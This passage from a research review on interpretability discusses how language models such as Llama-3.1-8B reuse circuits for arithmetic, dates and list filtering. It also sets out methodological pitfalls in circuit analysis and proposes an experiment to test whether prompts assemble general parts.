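so numbers that differ by a multiple of T share a position. The model uses periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. On the circle with period 5, for example, 6 sits at 1 and 8 sits at 3, so their sum sits at 4, which is also the position of 14. The model solves a small problem like this on each circle in parallel. The large circles give the approximate size of the sum, and the small ones separate neighbouring numbers. On the circle with period 2, for instance, 14 and 15 are on opposite sides.

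The model uses these periods for all of these tasks, even though they suit decimal numbers and not the twelve months or the seven days of the week. Inputs to successor heads had already shown signs of such a code. In them, the representations of "2", "32", "twelve" and "February" share a feature for numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 10.

To test whether the tasks share an addition step, Feucht and colleagues took the part of the residual stream that carries the result in one task and copied it into another task. When they copied it from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February", and did so about as often as it normally answers such questions correctly. When they copied it from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum, the model answered 14, or sometimes 114, in over 60% of cases, and never gave a month. The copied result also differed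 between 3 and 15, although both lead to March.

This test also showed where some of the model's mistakes arose. For many questions with larger numbers, such as "twenty months after October", the model gave the wrong month. But 63% of the transplants from these questions produced the correct sum, which is 30 in this example. In those cases, the model had added correctly and made its error when converting the sum to a month.

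Much of the adding happens in 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. Removing all the other neurons in that MLP instead reduced it only to 86%. All but one of the neurons that met the researchers' criterion for months, weekdays or hours were among these 28.

Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* calls the mechanism a "general-purpose addition module". The name is fair, because the same neurons perform the same operation in several tasks. One experiment gives weaker support than the others, because moving the sum to new positions on the circles changed the month only after the researchers made the circles many times larger than normal. Goodfire acknowledges that this leaves the account incomplete.

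The conversion from sums to months does not seem to be as general. Llama-3.1-8B could not reliably solve explicit problems about remainders after division by 12, even though turning 14 into February is equivalent to finding such a remainder. Feucht and colleagues also tested only forward counting in three familiar cycles. A model's training data probably included many questions about dates and times, so the model may have used the whole arrangement before. The experiments don't show whether a prompt could connect the same neurons to a calendar the user had just invented.

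In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku added two-digit numbers along parallel paths, one for the approximate size of the sum and another for its last digit. The model also shared components between written sums and other text. For example, a feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was active in a citation whose year could be calculated from the journal's volume number.

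### A bag of heuristics

An earlier paper, *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024), makes arithmetic look much less orderly. It traces circuits for the four basic operations in four models, including Llama-3-8B, which is closely related to the model that Feucht and colleagues studied. A few attention heads bring the two numbers and the operator to the end of the prompt, and MLPs in the second half of the model produce the answer.

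About 200 neurons per layer were enough for the arithmetic, and most of them followed simple rules. For "226 − 68 =", one neuron is active because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to even numbers, to numbers with a certain remainder, or to pairs of identical numbers. Each neuron raises the scores of many candidates rather than computing 158 itself, and 158 scores highest because it fits more of these rules than the other candidates do.

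Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". When they ablated all the neurons that followed one type of rule, accuracy on the problems that rule covered fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. The other rules still supported the right answer. On problems the model got wrong, the neurons added less in total to the right answer's score, even though these problems matched slightly more rules than the ones it got right. In Pythia-6.9B, the rules formed gradually during training, without the sudden change from a shortcut to a general solution that researchers have seen in small models.

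The heuristics also differed between operations. About 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it, so more than half were also important for at least one of the other three.

The two accounts of addition conflict less than they seem to. A neuron that responds when the sum is odd follows a simple rule, like the neurons Nikankin and colleagues described. Together with neurons for the other periods, it forms part of a method that works for most sums. The accounts also differ in scope, since Feucht and colleagues explained 28 neurons in one layer, while Nikankin and colleagues' addition circuit had 3,200 neurons in 16 layers. The model may have a compact part that adds and many other rules that adjust the answer.

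A bag of heuristics can also be a general part, if the same group of neurons does the same work in different tasks.

### The same sum in different formats

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, looked for the heuristic neurons in written sums, Python code and word problems. In three Llama models, a small set of neurons was important in all three formats. The overlap was greatest for the 50 to 100 most important neurons in each layer and declined when the comparison included less important ones. The shared neurons also tended to follow the same types of rule in each format.

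Naganna and colleagues then took problems that a model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction. They conclude that the failures come from the state of a shared circuit, not from separate circuits for each format. However, the copied activations came from late layers, by which point the successful run had probably already worked out the answer. The experiment shows that the model can use these neurons' output in either format, but the copying may have just transferred the answer.

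de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, asked whether overlap between circuits could predict success. They gave 13 models the same 2,000 sums in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. To find the circuit for each format, they swapped plus and minus signs and estimated which neurons in the MLPs accounted for the change in the model's own answer. This works even when most answers are wrong. They then measured the overlap between the top 1% of neurons for words and the top 1% for digits as a Jaccard similarity.

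| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with the circuit for digits |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 |

An overlap of 0.145 means that about a quarter of the neurons on each list are also on the other. This is far more than chance would produce, but most of the neurons are not shared. Models with more overlap also did better in English (a correlation of 0.75) and in Spanish (0.58), but the trend in Italian was not statistically significant.

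The same pattern appeared for individual sums. When a model solving a sum in words hardly used its circuit for digits, its answer was almost always wrong. When it did use this circuit, the answer was more likely, but not certain, to be right. This would be expected if the model must first convert the words into a form that a shared adding part can use, since that step or a later one could fail. But de Varda and colleagues point out that they cannot tell what the neurons compute. A general measure of the model's uncertainty also predicted success at least as well as circuit use did, and clearly better in Spanish and Italian.

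These results seem to conflict with the large effects that Naganna and colleagues found, but the two groups selected their problems differently. Naganna and colleagues identified neurons using only problems that the model had solved, while de Varda and colleagues also included problems it had failed to solve, on which it may never have used the shared neurons.

Some kinds of tasks appear to share few components. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) found that circuits for arithmetic were largely separate from those for language, even in a pair of parsing tasks designed to bring out what the two have in common. The two parsing circuits sometimes contained similar components, but neither could do the other's task, so circuits that share components may still not be interchangeable.

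### Finding items in a list

General parts also appear in tasks other than arithmetic. In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) studied how a 70-billion-parameter Llama model picks out items that meet a condition, such as the one fruit in a list of objects. They compared this to the "filter" function in programming, which returns the items in a list that satisfy a given condition.

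The model finds the item that meets the condition mostly by using certain attention heads in the middle layers, called *filter heads*. At the end of the prompt, each filter head forms a query vector that represents the condition, compares it with a key vector that represents each item, and attends to the item that matches best. To test this, Sen Sharma and colleagues took the query vectors from a prompt about finding a fruit in one list and put them into a prompt about finding a vehicle in another. The model then usually chose the fruit in the second list.

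They had located the heads using questions about types of object, and then used the same heads for other conditions:

| Condition | Transplants after which the model chose the predicted item |
|---|---|
| Type of object | 86% |
| Person's profession | 84% |
| Country of a landmark | 58% |
| Person's nationality | 50% |
| Rhymes with a given word | 4% |

The vectors also worked when the two prompts were in different languages or presented the list differently. Ablating 79 filter heads, fewer than 2% of the model's heads, cut accuracy on choosing an item from 100% to 22.5%, while ablating random heads hardly changed it. Function-vector heads could not replace them, so the heads that represent a task are not necessarily the ones that carry out its steps.

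Filter heads are close to what an interpreter would need, because the same set of heads can apply many conditions, depending on the prompt. Sen Sharma and colleagues also added together the query vectors for "fruit" and "vehicle", and the model then chose a fruit or a vehicle in 65% of cases. This is evidence that the model can use a combined condition, although the combination came from the experimenters rather than from the prompt.

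However, the heads handle only a limited range of conditions. They could not find rhymes, much as the label memory that Gao and Gao studied could not sort words by their third letter. Both mechanisms seem to depend on earlier layers to supply the relevant property in a usable form. Ablating the identified filter heads also made little difference to two other tasks. Accuracy stayed at about 90% for counting matching items and nearly 99% for checking whether a match existed.

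As with indirect-object identification, a model can use different mechanisms for the same task depending on the prompt's wording. If the question comes before the list, the model can check each item as it reads it and store a mark on the ones that match. When Sen Sharma and colleagues transplanted such a mark onto an item that did not satisfy the condition, the model chose that item. The marks had little influence when the question came after the list. So if ablating a part doesn't impair the task under one wording, the model may still use that part under another.

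### Vectors for steps of reasoning

The tasks so far take one step or a few. In *Algorithmic Primitives and Compositional Geometry of Reasoning in Language Models*, Lippl, McGee and colleagues (2025) looked for shared steps in longer reasoning. They used tasks including the travelling salesperson problem, where the goal is to find the shortest route through a set of places. They divided the activations of the model Phi-4 into 50 clusters and looked at the text that went with each. Some clusters matched recognisable steps, such as going to the nearest place next, computing a distance or checking a result. The researchers call these steps *algorithmic primitives*.

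For each step, they averaged the outputs of 35 attention heads to make a vector, much as Todd and colleagues did to make function vectors. Adding the vector for "nearest place next" raised the share of routes that followed this rule by 56%. A vector for comparing and checking raised the number of checks more than sevenfold. But the vectors were not very selective. The vector for computing distances also tripled the number of checks, and the one for "nearest place next" doubled it. These figures are for each vector's most effective layer and strength, so they show the largest effects rather than typical ones.

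A simpler experiment combined two steps. In one task, the model named the last point of a path, and in another, it chose the point with the higher reward. A third task required both steps, because the model had to compare the last points of two paths. When the vectors for the two simple tasks were added together, Llama-3-8B did the combined task without examples about as well as it normally did with examples. The effect was weaker in Phi-4 and its reasoning version.

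This sum of vectors is better evidence for recombination than the earlier one, which produced the capital of the last country in a list. Comparing the rewards at the ends of two paths is an unusual task, so a model is less likely to have a stored circuit for it. But the sum shows only that the model can respond to the two signals together. Lippl and colleagues did not ablate the parts for the simple tasks to test whether the combined task depends on them.

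They also transferred vectors between tasks. A vector from the simple task of naming the first point of a path made Phi-4 mention the first point more often while it worked on a travelling salesperson problem. This is consistent with the two tasks sharing a component. Other transfers are harder to interpret. A vector for planning the final answer, taken from competition mathematics, made the model generate more routes, but it may have changed the general style of the reasoning instead of triggering one particular operation.

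### Models as tables of shallow circuits

Some people who discuss these findings suggest, more generally, that a language model is something like a huge lookup table whose entries are small circuits. The circuits are shallow because a forward pass has a fixed number of layers, so longer procedures depend on written tokens. But the layers are wide and can hold a great many circuits side by side, especially if the circuits share neurons, which researchers call *computation in superposition*. Another shallow mechanism recognises features of the prompt and selects which circuits to use.

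In this version of the selection account, a single pass selects circuits and written reasoning assembles them. Supporters point out that models often try one familiar strategy after another and seldom use the details of a failure to develop a new one. That observation is informal and could have other explanations.

One objection to the idea of a separate circuit for every task is that it overestimates how many circuits fit into a model. A layer can represent far more features than it has neurons, but each circuit also needs weights to connect its features, and the number of weights is the tighter limit. A model may therefore be unable to hold a separate circuit for every task, which would make shared parts more likely.

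Critics also dispute the role of written tokens. A single token carries little information from one pass to the next, but attention also gives later passes access to the internal states at earlier positions. Although a layer can only read what earlier layers produced, this access lets a model carry forward an intermediate result that it never wrote down.

Others accept that most circuits are shallow but deny that this makes them specialised or limited. The addition neurons in Llama-3.1-8B occupy one layer, yet the model uses them for sums, months, weekdays and hours. Simple logic gates can also be combined into any program, so the whole may behave very differently from its parts.

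The strongest disagreement is about how much of a forward pass one circuit takes up. If each circuit ran from the first layer to the last, a model could combine circuits only by writing tokens. Critics expect circuits to be much shorter, with each circuit's output determining which circuit runs next. The results on the questions about months support the critics on this point, because the model converts a month to a number, computes a sum, and converts the sum back to a month before it writes a word.

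## What would show that a prompt-built circuit uses general parts

Most of the results so far have more than one possible explanation. For example, Llama-3.1-8B uses the same neurons to add months as it does to add hours, but it may have learned the whole circuit during training. To show that a model combined general parts for a new task in response to a prompt, an experiment would have to meet five requirements.

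| Requirement | Explanation that it excludes |
|---|---|
| The task is new to the model | The prompt selected a stored circuit for the whole task |
| The experimenter found the parts on other tasks | The task has its own specialised circuit, which the experimenter has divided into pieces |
| Each part performs the same operation in the new task | The tasks share components that do different work in each, or that every task needs |
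| The prompt sets the connections between the parts | Training fixed the sequence, and the prompt only switches it on |
| The parts predict success and failure in advance | The experimenter adjusted the explanation to fit the results |

Results that met the requirements on novelty and connections would rule out the selection account for the task tested. Finding that the same parts perform the same function on other tasks would rule out an assembly of specialised parts. None of the five requirements rules out the interpreter account, because an interpreter also needs general parts. Ruling it out takes a separate test of whether one set of components carries out every operation.

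Novelty is the hardest requirement to check. Bayat Makou and colleagues counted how often each token occurs in the Pile, the public text collection used to train the Pythia models, and an experimenter could search it for a combined instruction. But the search could miss a program or worked example that contains the same combination in entirely different words. To rule that out, the experimenter would have to train a model from scratch on data that omits some combinations.

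Li and colleagues met the requirement about other tasks by choosing heads on strings of letters and then using the same heads for the task with written reports. Choosing heads again for the reports would have shown only that the new task had important heads too.

### How many heads two tasks share by chance

If an experimenter picks m heads for one task and n for another at random from a model with N heads, the two sets share mn/N heads on average. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so two random sets of 20 share an average of 400/1,024, or about 0.39 heads. But important heads tend to cluster in certain layers. If the experimenter picks both sets at random from only the 320 heads in ten middle layers, the average rises to 400/320, or 1.25.

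The probability of sharing exactly k heads is

C(20, k) · C(N − 20, 20 − k) / C(N, 20)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Davidson and colleagues found that instructions and examples shared four of their top 20 heads in Llama-3.1-8B. Four or more would occur by chance about 0.04% of the time with 1,024 candidates, but 2.8% of the time with 320. An experimenter who compares six operations makes 15 comparisons, so at 2.8% each there is about a one-in-three chance that at least one pair shares four heads by accident. A fair comparison therefore draws random sets with the same number of heads in each layer as the real ones.

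### Why overlap above chance is not enough

Even an overlap far above chance may come from components that every task needs. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits from five models for six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic, indirect-object identification and school science questions. With one extraction method, circuits for different tasks had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.56. Circuits extracted for the same task with two different methods had a similarity of only 0.23, so the choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did.

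They then ablated each circuit. With the method that gave the 0.56, removing a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits contained the same 17 components. Fourteen were whole MLPs and three were attention heads, one of which was an attention sink. Ablating such components would harm both "reverse the word" and "name the capital", even if the two tasks had no operation in common.

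Li and Subramani got the opposite result when they built circuits from single neurons. Ablating a task's own circuit lowered performance on that task by 27 to 29 points more than ablating another task's circuit. But on average, only about 4% of the neurons in the circuit for one example recurred in the circuits for at least half of the task's other examples. So comparing whole MLPs will show shared parts almost everywhere, while comparing neurons may miss a part that uses different neurons for different words.

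Addition was an exception. When Li and Subramani ablated only the components that addition did not share with the other task in a pair, addition lost 95% of its accuracy, while the other tasks lost 25% on average. Experimenters should look for this selective damage when testing whether a part performs one operation.

### Heads that attend to the right word without causing the answer

Attention patterns can be misleading evidence of what a head contributes, as in one case from Xu's June 2026 comparison of three models. In indirect-object identification, a mover head should attend to the recipient's name. Xu picked the five heads in Pythia 1B that did this most selectively, the best of which gave the right name about 20 times as much attention as the wrong one. Ablating all five raised accuracy by 7 percentage points. Ablating random heads from the same layers raised it by 2.7 points on average,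 with a standard deviation of 4, so the larger gain may not mean that the five heads were doing harm, but the answer clearly did not depend on them. Ablating a group of heads that attend to the previous token cut accuracy from 90% to about 8%.

The five heads did contribute, however. Ablating five other heads, which attend to the giver's name, caused a 33-point drop, but ablating both groups together caused a 53-point drop, and the model then scored the wrong name higher on average. Testing only one group at a time can hide what components do together, as it could with instruction vectors if their effects are superadditive.

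Ablation can also have an effect that barely changes accuracy. In OLMoE 1B-7B, ablating the heads that attend to the giver's name left accuracy almost unchanged, but the gap by which the model scored the right name above the wrong one fell from 3.95 to 0.95. Xu therefore uses ablation and a comparison with ten random sets to sort groups of heads into five types: primary causes, secondary causes, correlates, interferers and heads with no effect.

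### Several circuits for the same behaviour

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found a circuit for indirect-object identification in GPT-2, then searched for another while penalising every connection the first one used. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections. Each chose the right name in every case with all other connections set to zero, yet they shared only 96 connections. GPT-2 has about 32,500 candidate connections, so two random sets of these sizes would share about 46.

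Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms for one task coexist in normal operation, but another of their results makes this less certain. When they removed one circuit and left the rest of the model running, accuracy fell to about 46%, although more than 90% of the other circuit remained. Their search also adjusts the set of connections until it works with about 96% of the model switched off, which never happens in normal use, so some of the circuits it finds may work only in that state.

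Researchers can check every possibility in a tiny network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained one with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 subnetworks that computed it perfectly, and each had on average 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates. When they trained networks on several logical functions at once, the number of valid explanations fell, at least up to four functions, which is a reason to test proposed parts on many tasks together.

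Méloux and colleagues note that several explanations may be acceptable if the aim is only to predict or control behaviour. The most useful explanation for judging whether parts are general is one that also works on tasks not used to find it. A modest first test is to try a circuit on another version of its task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) did this for 136 pairs of variants, and each circuit worked on the other variant in only 43 pairs. Bayat Makou and colleagues had found that circuits for rare and common tokens were largely interchangeable, but they had changed only the tokens.

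The ablation method can also change the conclusion. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports a case in which setting neurons to zero and replacing their values with values from other inputs led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons. A claim that a part is necessary should hold under both methods.

### Mappings that can fit any algorithm

Some experimenters start from an algorithm instead of a circuit. They propose an intermediate value, such as the reversed word, and look for a mapping from the model's activations to this value. Then they swap the value between two runs. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps that change the model's answer as they would in the algorithm.

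Whether a network appears to implement an algorithm depends on how flexible the mapping between them is. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that with no limit on flexibility, any network that solves a task can be mapped to any algorithm for that task, under fairly mild assumptions such as that different inputs never produce identical activations. In practice, a mapping that was itself a neural network matched Pythia models with random weights to an algorithm for indirect-object identification with 100% accuracy, even though the models could not do the task. The models had learned nothing, so the mapping must have supplied the solution. The mapping failed on names absent from its training data.

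Many researchers avoid this problem by allowing only linear mappings, which can rotate or stretch the activation space but not bend it. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show that linear mappings can mislead as well. They imagine a model that makes verbs agree with their subjects, with an added neuron that records whether the subject is male or female. No other part of the model reads this neuron, so it should be impossible to show that the subject's gender determines whether the verb is singular or plural.

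The test can still succeed, as an example with two numbers shows. The first number is the gender neuron, which is −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman". The second controls the verb, which is singular below zero and plural above. Both subjects are singular, so their states are (−1, −0.5) and (1, −0.5). Suppose the mapping treats the diagonal direction (1, 1) as a single feature. Copying that feature's value from "woman" to "man" adds (1, 1) to the state of "man", which becomes (0, 0.5), and the verb turns plural. The gender signal changes the verb only because the mapping connects them. Sutter and colleagues call the result a *parasite feature*.

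Llama-3.1-8B's arithmetic is a more worrying case. Schoolbook addition carries a one when the units add up to more than nine, so a researcher might reasonably look for a "carry" feature. Researchers used a slightly stretched linear mapping to find one in layer 20. Copying its value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81, and swaps of this kind often worked. But removing the two dimensions that the mapping used lowered accuracy on ordinary addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Other components might have compensated for the removal, but the same signal could also change answers by amounts other than ten, which a true carry could not do.

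A successful swap shows that an experimenter can control the answer through a feature. To show that the model itself uses the feature, the experimenter also has to remove it and find that the model does worse on the ordinary task.

### A worked case: the grid in the activations

A dispute about representations that form while a model reads its prompt involves several of these problems. Researchers placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", on a four-by-four grid. Without showing Llama-3.1-8B the grid, they gave it a long random walk in which each word was a neighbour of the one before. The model gradually learned to continue with valid neighbours. When the researchers averaged the late-layer activations for each word and plotted them in two dimensions, the words formed the grid. They concluded that the model had reorganised its representations to match the grid and that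 this allowed it to do the task.

Their critics proposed a simpler explanation. If "bird" once followed "apple", an induction head can predict "bird" the next time "apple" appears. Consecutive words in the walk are always neighbours, so this copying gives a valid continuation every time without requiring a map.

The critics also had an explanation for the plot. Previous-token heads add traces of a word's neighbours to its activations, so averaging the activations for "apple" over many occurrences gives a blend of "apple" and all the words next to it. To test whether this blending could be enough to produce the grid, the critics gave 16 grid positions random vectors and mixed each one with its neighbours once. A two-dimensional plot of the results showed the grid.

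The critics distinguished between the two explanations by ablating attention heads. Removing the 32 strongest induction heads greatly reduced accuracy but left the grid intact, so an intact grid was not enough for good performance. Removing previous-token heads disrupted both accuracy and the grid, as the critics' explanation predicts. They had identified both kinds of head on another task, using repeated random sequences. The prompt supplied new pairs of words to an existing mechanism, with no sign that it arranged the parts in a new way.

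The simpler explanation is still incomplete. For example, it does not explain why the grid becomes clear only after many words, even though previous-token heads are active from the start of the prompt. The result also does not rule out useful reorganisation in other tasks. The most direct test would be to move the representation of "apple" to another place on the grid and see whether the model then predicts the neighbours of that place.

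### An experiment with six operations

The running example is a poor choice for a full test, because reversing a word and shifting its letters give the same result in either order. A better experiment would include it among pairs made from six operations on short strings of letters:

- reverse the letters
- replace each letter with the next one in the alphabet
- delete the first letter
- move the first letter to the end
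- double every vowel
- sort the letters alphabetically

Six string operations give 6 × 5 = 30 ordered pairs, each written as an instruction such as "delete the first letter, then reverse the rest". Order can affect the result in 18 of these pairs. The model should answer immediately with a single letter from a stated position in the result, so that it cannot write down the intermediate string.

Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025), cited by Li and Subramani, found that similar string-editing operations have overlapping circuits, which can be combined to represent more complex operations. In the experiment proposed here, the prompt has to make the model combine its circuits.

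The experimenter first looks for the components that carry out each operation when it appears alone. For the shift, this means comparing runs that ask for a shift of one place with runs that ask for two. The experimenter should use several wordings, repeat the extraction, and keep only the components that appear in most extractions, as Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend. The experimenter puts components that matter for all six operations in a separate set, since ablating them would hurt performance on every pair.

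The 30 ordered pairs come from 15 combinations. The experimenter uses both orders of ten combinations to choose the settings, such as the strength of each intervention, without changing the parts, and keeps both orders of the other five for testing. This keeps "shift, then reverse" and "reverse, then shift", which have the same answer, in the same group.

These 20 pairs also provide a formula for predicting accuracy. If the model carries out operation i alone with accuracy sᵢ and operation j with accuracy sⱼ, a simple prediction for the pair is

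accuracy = h · sᵢ · sⱼ

where h measures how often the result of one step reaches the next in a usable form. With accuracies of 0.95 and 0.90 and an h of 0.8, the model should get about 68% of such problems right. The experimenter writes down predictions for the ten test pairs before running them. A rival formula should use how common each combination is in the training text, and another should use the model's own uncertainty, which predicted success well in de Varda and colleagues' experiments.

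**Ablating.** Removing the parts for one operation should harm only the pairs that contain it. Each operation occurs in ten of the 30 pairs. Among the ten test pairs, six separate ablations give 60 results, of which 20 should show a large drop and 40 little or none. For operation k, the selectivity is

Gₖ = (average drop in pairs with k) − (average drop in pairs without k)

To test whether the pattern could be due to chance, the experimenter can compute the total selectivity for all 720 ways of assigning the six sets of parts to the six operations. The true assignment would have the highest total by chance 1 time in 720. The experimenter can also compare the parts with random components from the same layers.

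Removing a part should also produce a predictable wrong answer. Suppose the model has to reverse "cup", shift each letter forward by one and give the first letter, which is "q". Without the shifting part it should answer "p", and without the reversing part it should answer "d". A general loss of ability would not favour any particular wrong letter.

If the circuit uses general parts, replacing the shifting part's activations with those from a two-place shift should change "q" to "r" without affecting the reversal. The replacement activations should come from a run that only shifts, because those from a run that also reverses might already contain the finished answer.

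Ablation and swapping measure different things, and Li and colleagues score them separately. Let Δ be the change in the model's preference between two answers that an instruction normally causes, Δ′ the change that remains after ablation, and Γ the change that a swap produces:

removal = 1 − |Δ′| / |Δ|

recovery = 1 − |Δ − Γ| / |Δ|

If Δ is 4, an ablation that leaves a shift of 0.5 gets a removal score of 0.875, and a swap that produces a shift of 3 gets a recovery score of 0.75. A swap that produces a shift of 9 gets a recovery score of −0.25, because it moves the answer much further than the instruction does. A high removal score alone could mean that the ablation damaged the model, and a high recovery score alone could come from a parasite feature.

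One test is to change the order of the instructions. "Delete the first letter, then reverse" turns "cup" into "pu", and the opposite order gives "uc". If the prompt sets the connections, the same two parts should be active in both cases, but the output of the deleting part should affect the reversing part only when deletion comes first. Path patching can test for that connection. The model might instead work out directly which original letter belongs in the requested position, without forming the intermediate string. Path patching might then find no such connection, and the experimenter would have to look for parts that operate on positions.

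### What each account predicts

| Test | Selection | Assembly | Interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the test pairs | Depends on how familiar the pair is | Depends on how well the model does each step alone | Also depends on the single steps |
| Ablating the shifting part | Some pairs with a shift still work, because they have their own components | Every pair with a shift loses that step and keeps the other | The same, if the executor has a separate shifting part |
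| Reversing the order of the steps | Different components may be active | The same parts are active, with different connections | The same components and connections are active, with different contents |
| Looking for components that all six operations need | None are specific to written procedures | None are specific to written procedures | Ablating them stops every written procedure but leaves other tasks intact |

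The last test needs a control task, such as completing ordinary sentences or recalling facts. Without one, the 17 components that all of Li and Subramani's circuits shared would look like an executor.

The results may well differ between pairs. A model could have a stored circuit for reversing and shifting, which are common in puzzles, and still assemble one for sorting and then doubling the vowels. So the experimenter should report each pair separately instead of choosing one account for the whole model.

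Negative results also need careful interpretation. If ablating a part has no effect, the model may have a backup for it. If the model performs both operations well alone but fails on the pair, the connection between them may have failed. The experimenter can test this by writing a usable intermediate result into the activations, as Gao and Gao did with their missing class signal. If the second step then succeeds, the parts were available but the prompt had not connected them.

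### Calibrating the tests on known circuits

In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) say they know of no established way to obtain a unique or provably correct circuit for an ordinary language model. Researchers can instead build models whose circuits they know by writing a program in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer, and using a compiler called Tracr to turn it into weights. Compiled weights look unlike trained ones, so a benchmark called InterpBench provides transformers trained to keep the same circuits with more natural weights.

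The six-operation experiment needs at least three such models. One should have a separate circuit for each of the 30 pairs, another should have six parts that the prompt connects, and the third should have a general executor, for which Loom could be a starting point. Someone who doesn't know which model is which should run all the tests on all three. If the tests can't identify each model's design, their results on a language model mean little. A model with random weights should fail every test, and any mapping that succeeds on it is too flexible.

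Calibration also shows how many errors to expect. On 16 models with known circuits, Tan and colleagues' two methods ranked a true connection above a false one about 95% of the time in the median case. Methods this accurate can still include many false connections, because circuits are sparse. In a model with 2,000 connections, of which 50 belong to the circuit, a false-alarm rate of 5% would add nearly 100 wrong ones.

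Compiled circuits may be tidier than those that form in ordinary training, so the tests should also work on a trained model with known parts. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow different rules for different cues, and these models are an example of selection by a prompt. Before looking for circuits, the researchers directly ablated components in six of the models and confirmed that the two rules used different groups of components.

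They also found that a circuit's measured accuracy depends heavily on how it is scored. Many researchers keep every outgoing connection of each selected component, including connections that are not in the circuit. This raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. Testing whether the prompt assembles a circuit requires the stricter method, because a claim about how the prompt connects the parts is a claim about specific connections.

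### When the steps pass through text

If the model is allowed to reason in writing, it can write down an intermediate result such as "puc" after the first operation and use it in the second. Good performance would then show that the model can assemble a procedure over several forward passes, but not that it can join the parts within a single pass. The experimenter should therefore run the same pairs with and without written reasoning and report the results separately.

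A model does not always use the steps it writes. To check, an experimenter can stop the model after it writes "puc", change this to "pac" and let it continue. A model that relies on the text should answer "qbd". If it still answers "qvd", it either corrected the text or worked out the answer from the original word.

Starting a new prompt with only "puc" and the instruction to shift removes the internal states at earlier positions, which may hold more information than the written letters. If the model does worse on the new prompt, it had been using some information from those states, and if it does as well as before, the text contained everything it needed.

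The experimenter can then apply the tests for general parts to each stage. Ablating the shifting part while the model writes "puc" should change nothing, and ablating it afterwards should make the model repeat "puc" as its answer. The part should also be the same one the experimenter found when the model had to answer immediately. If it is different, the model has one way of shifting letters written in the text and another for letters that exist only in its activations. All these tests need access to the model's activations and full reasoning, so outside researchers can run them only on open models.
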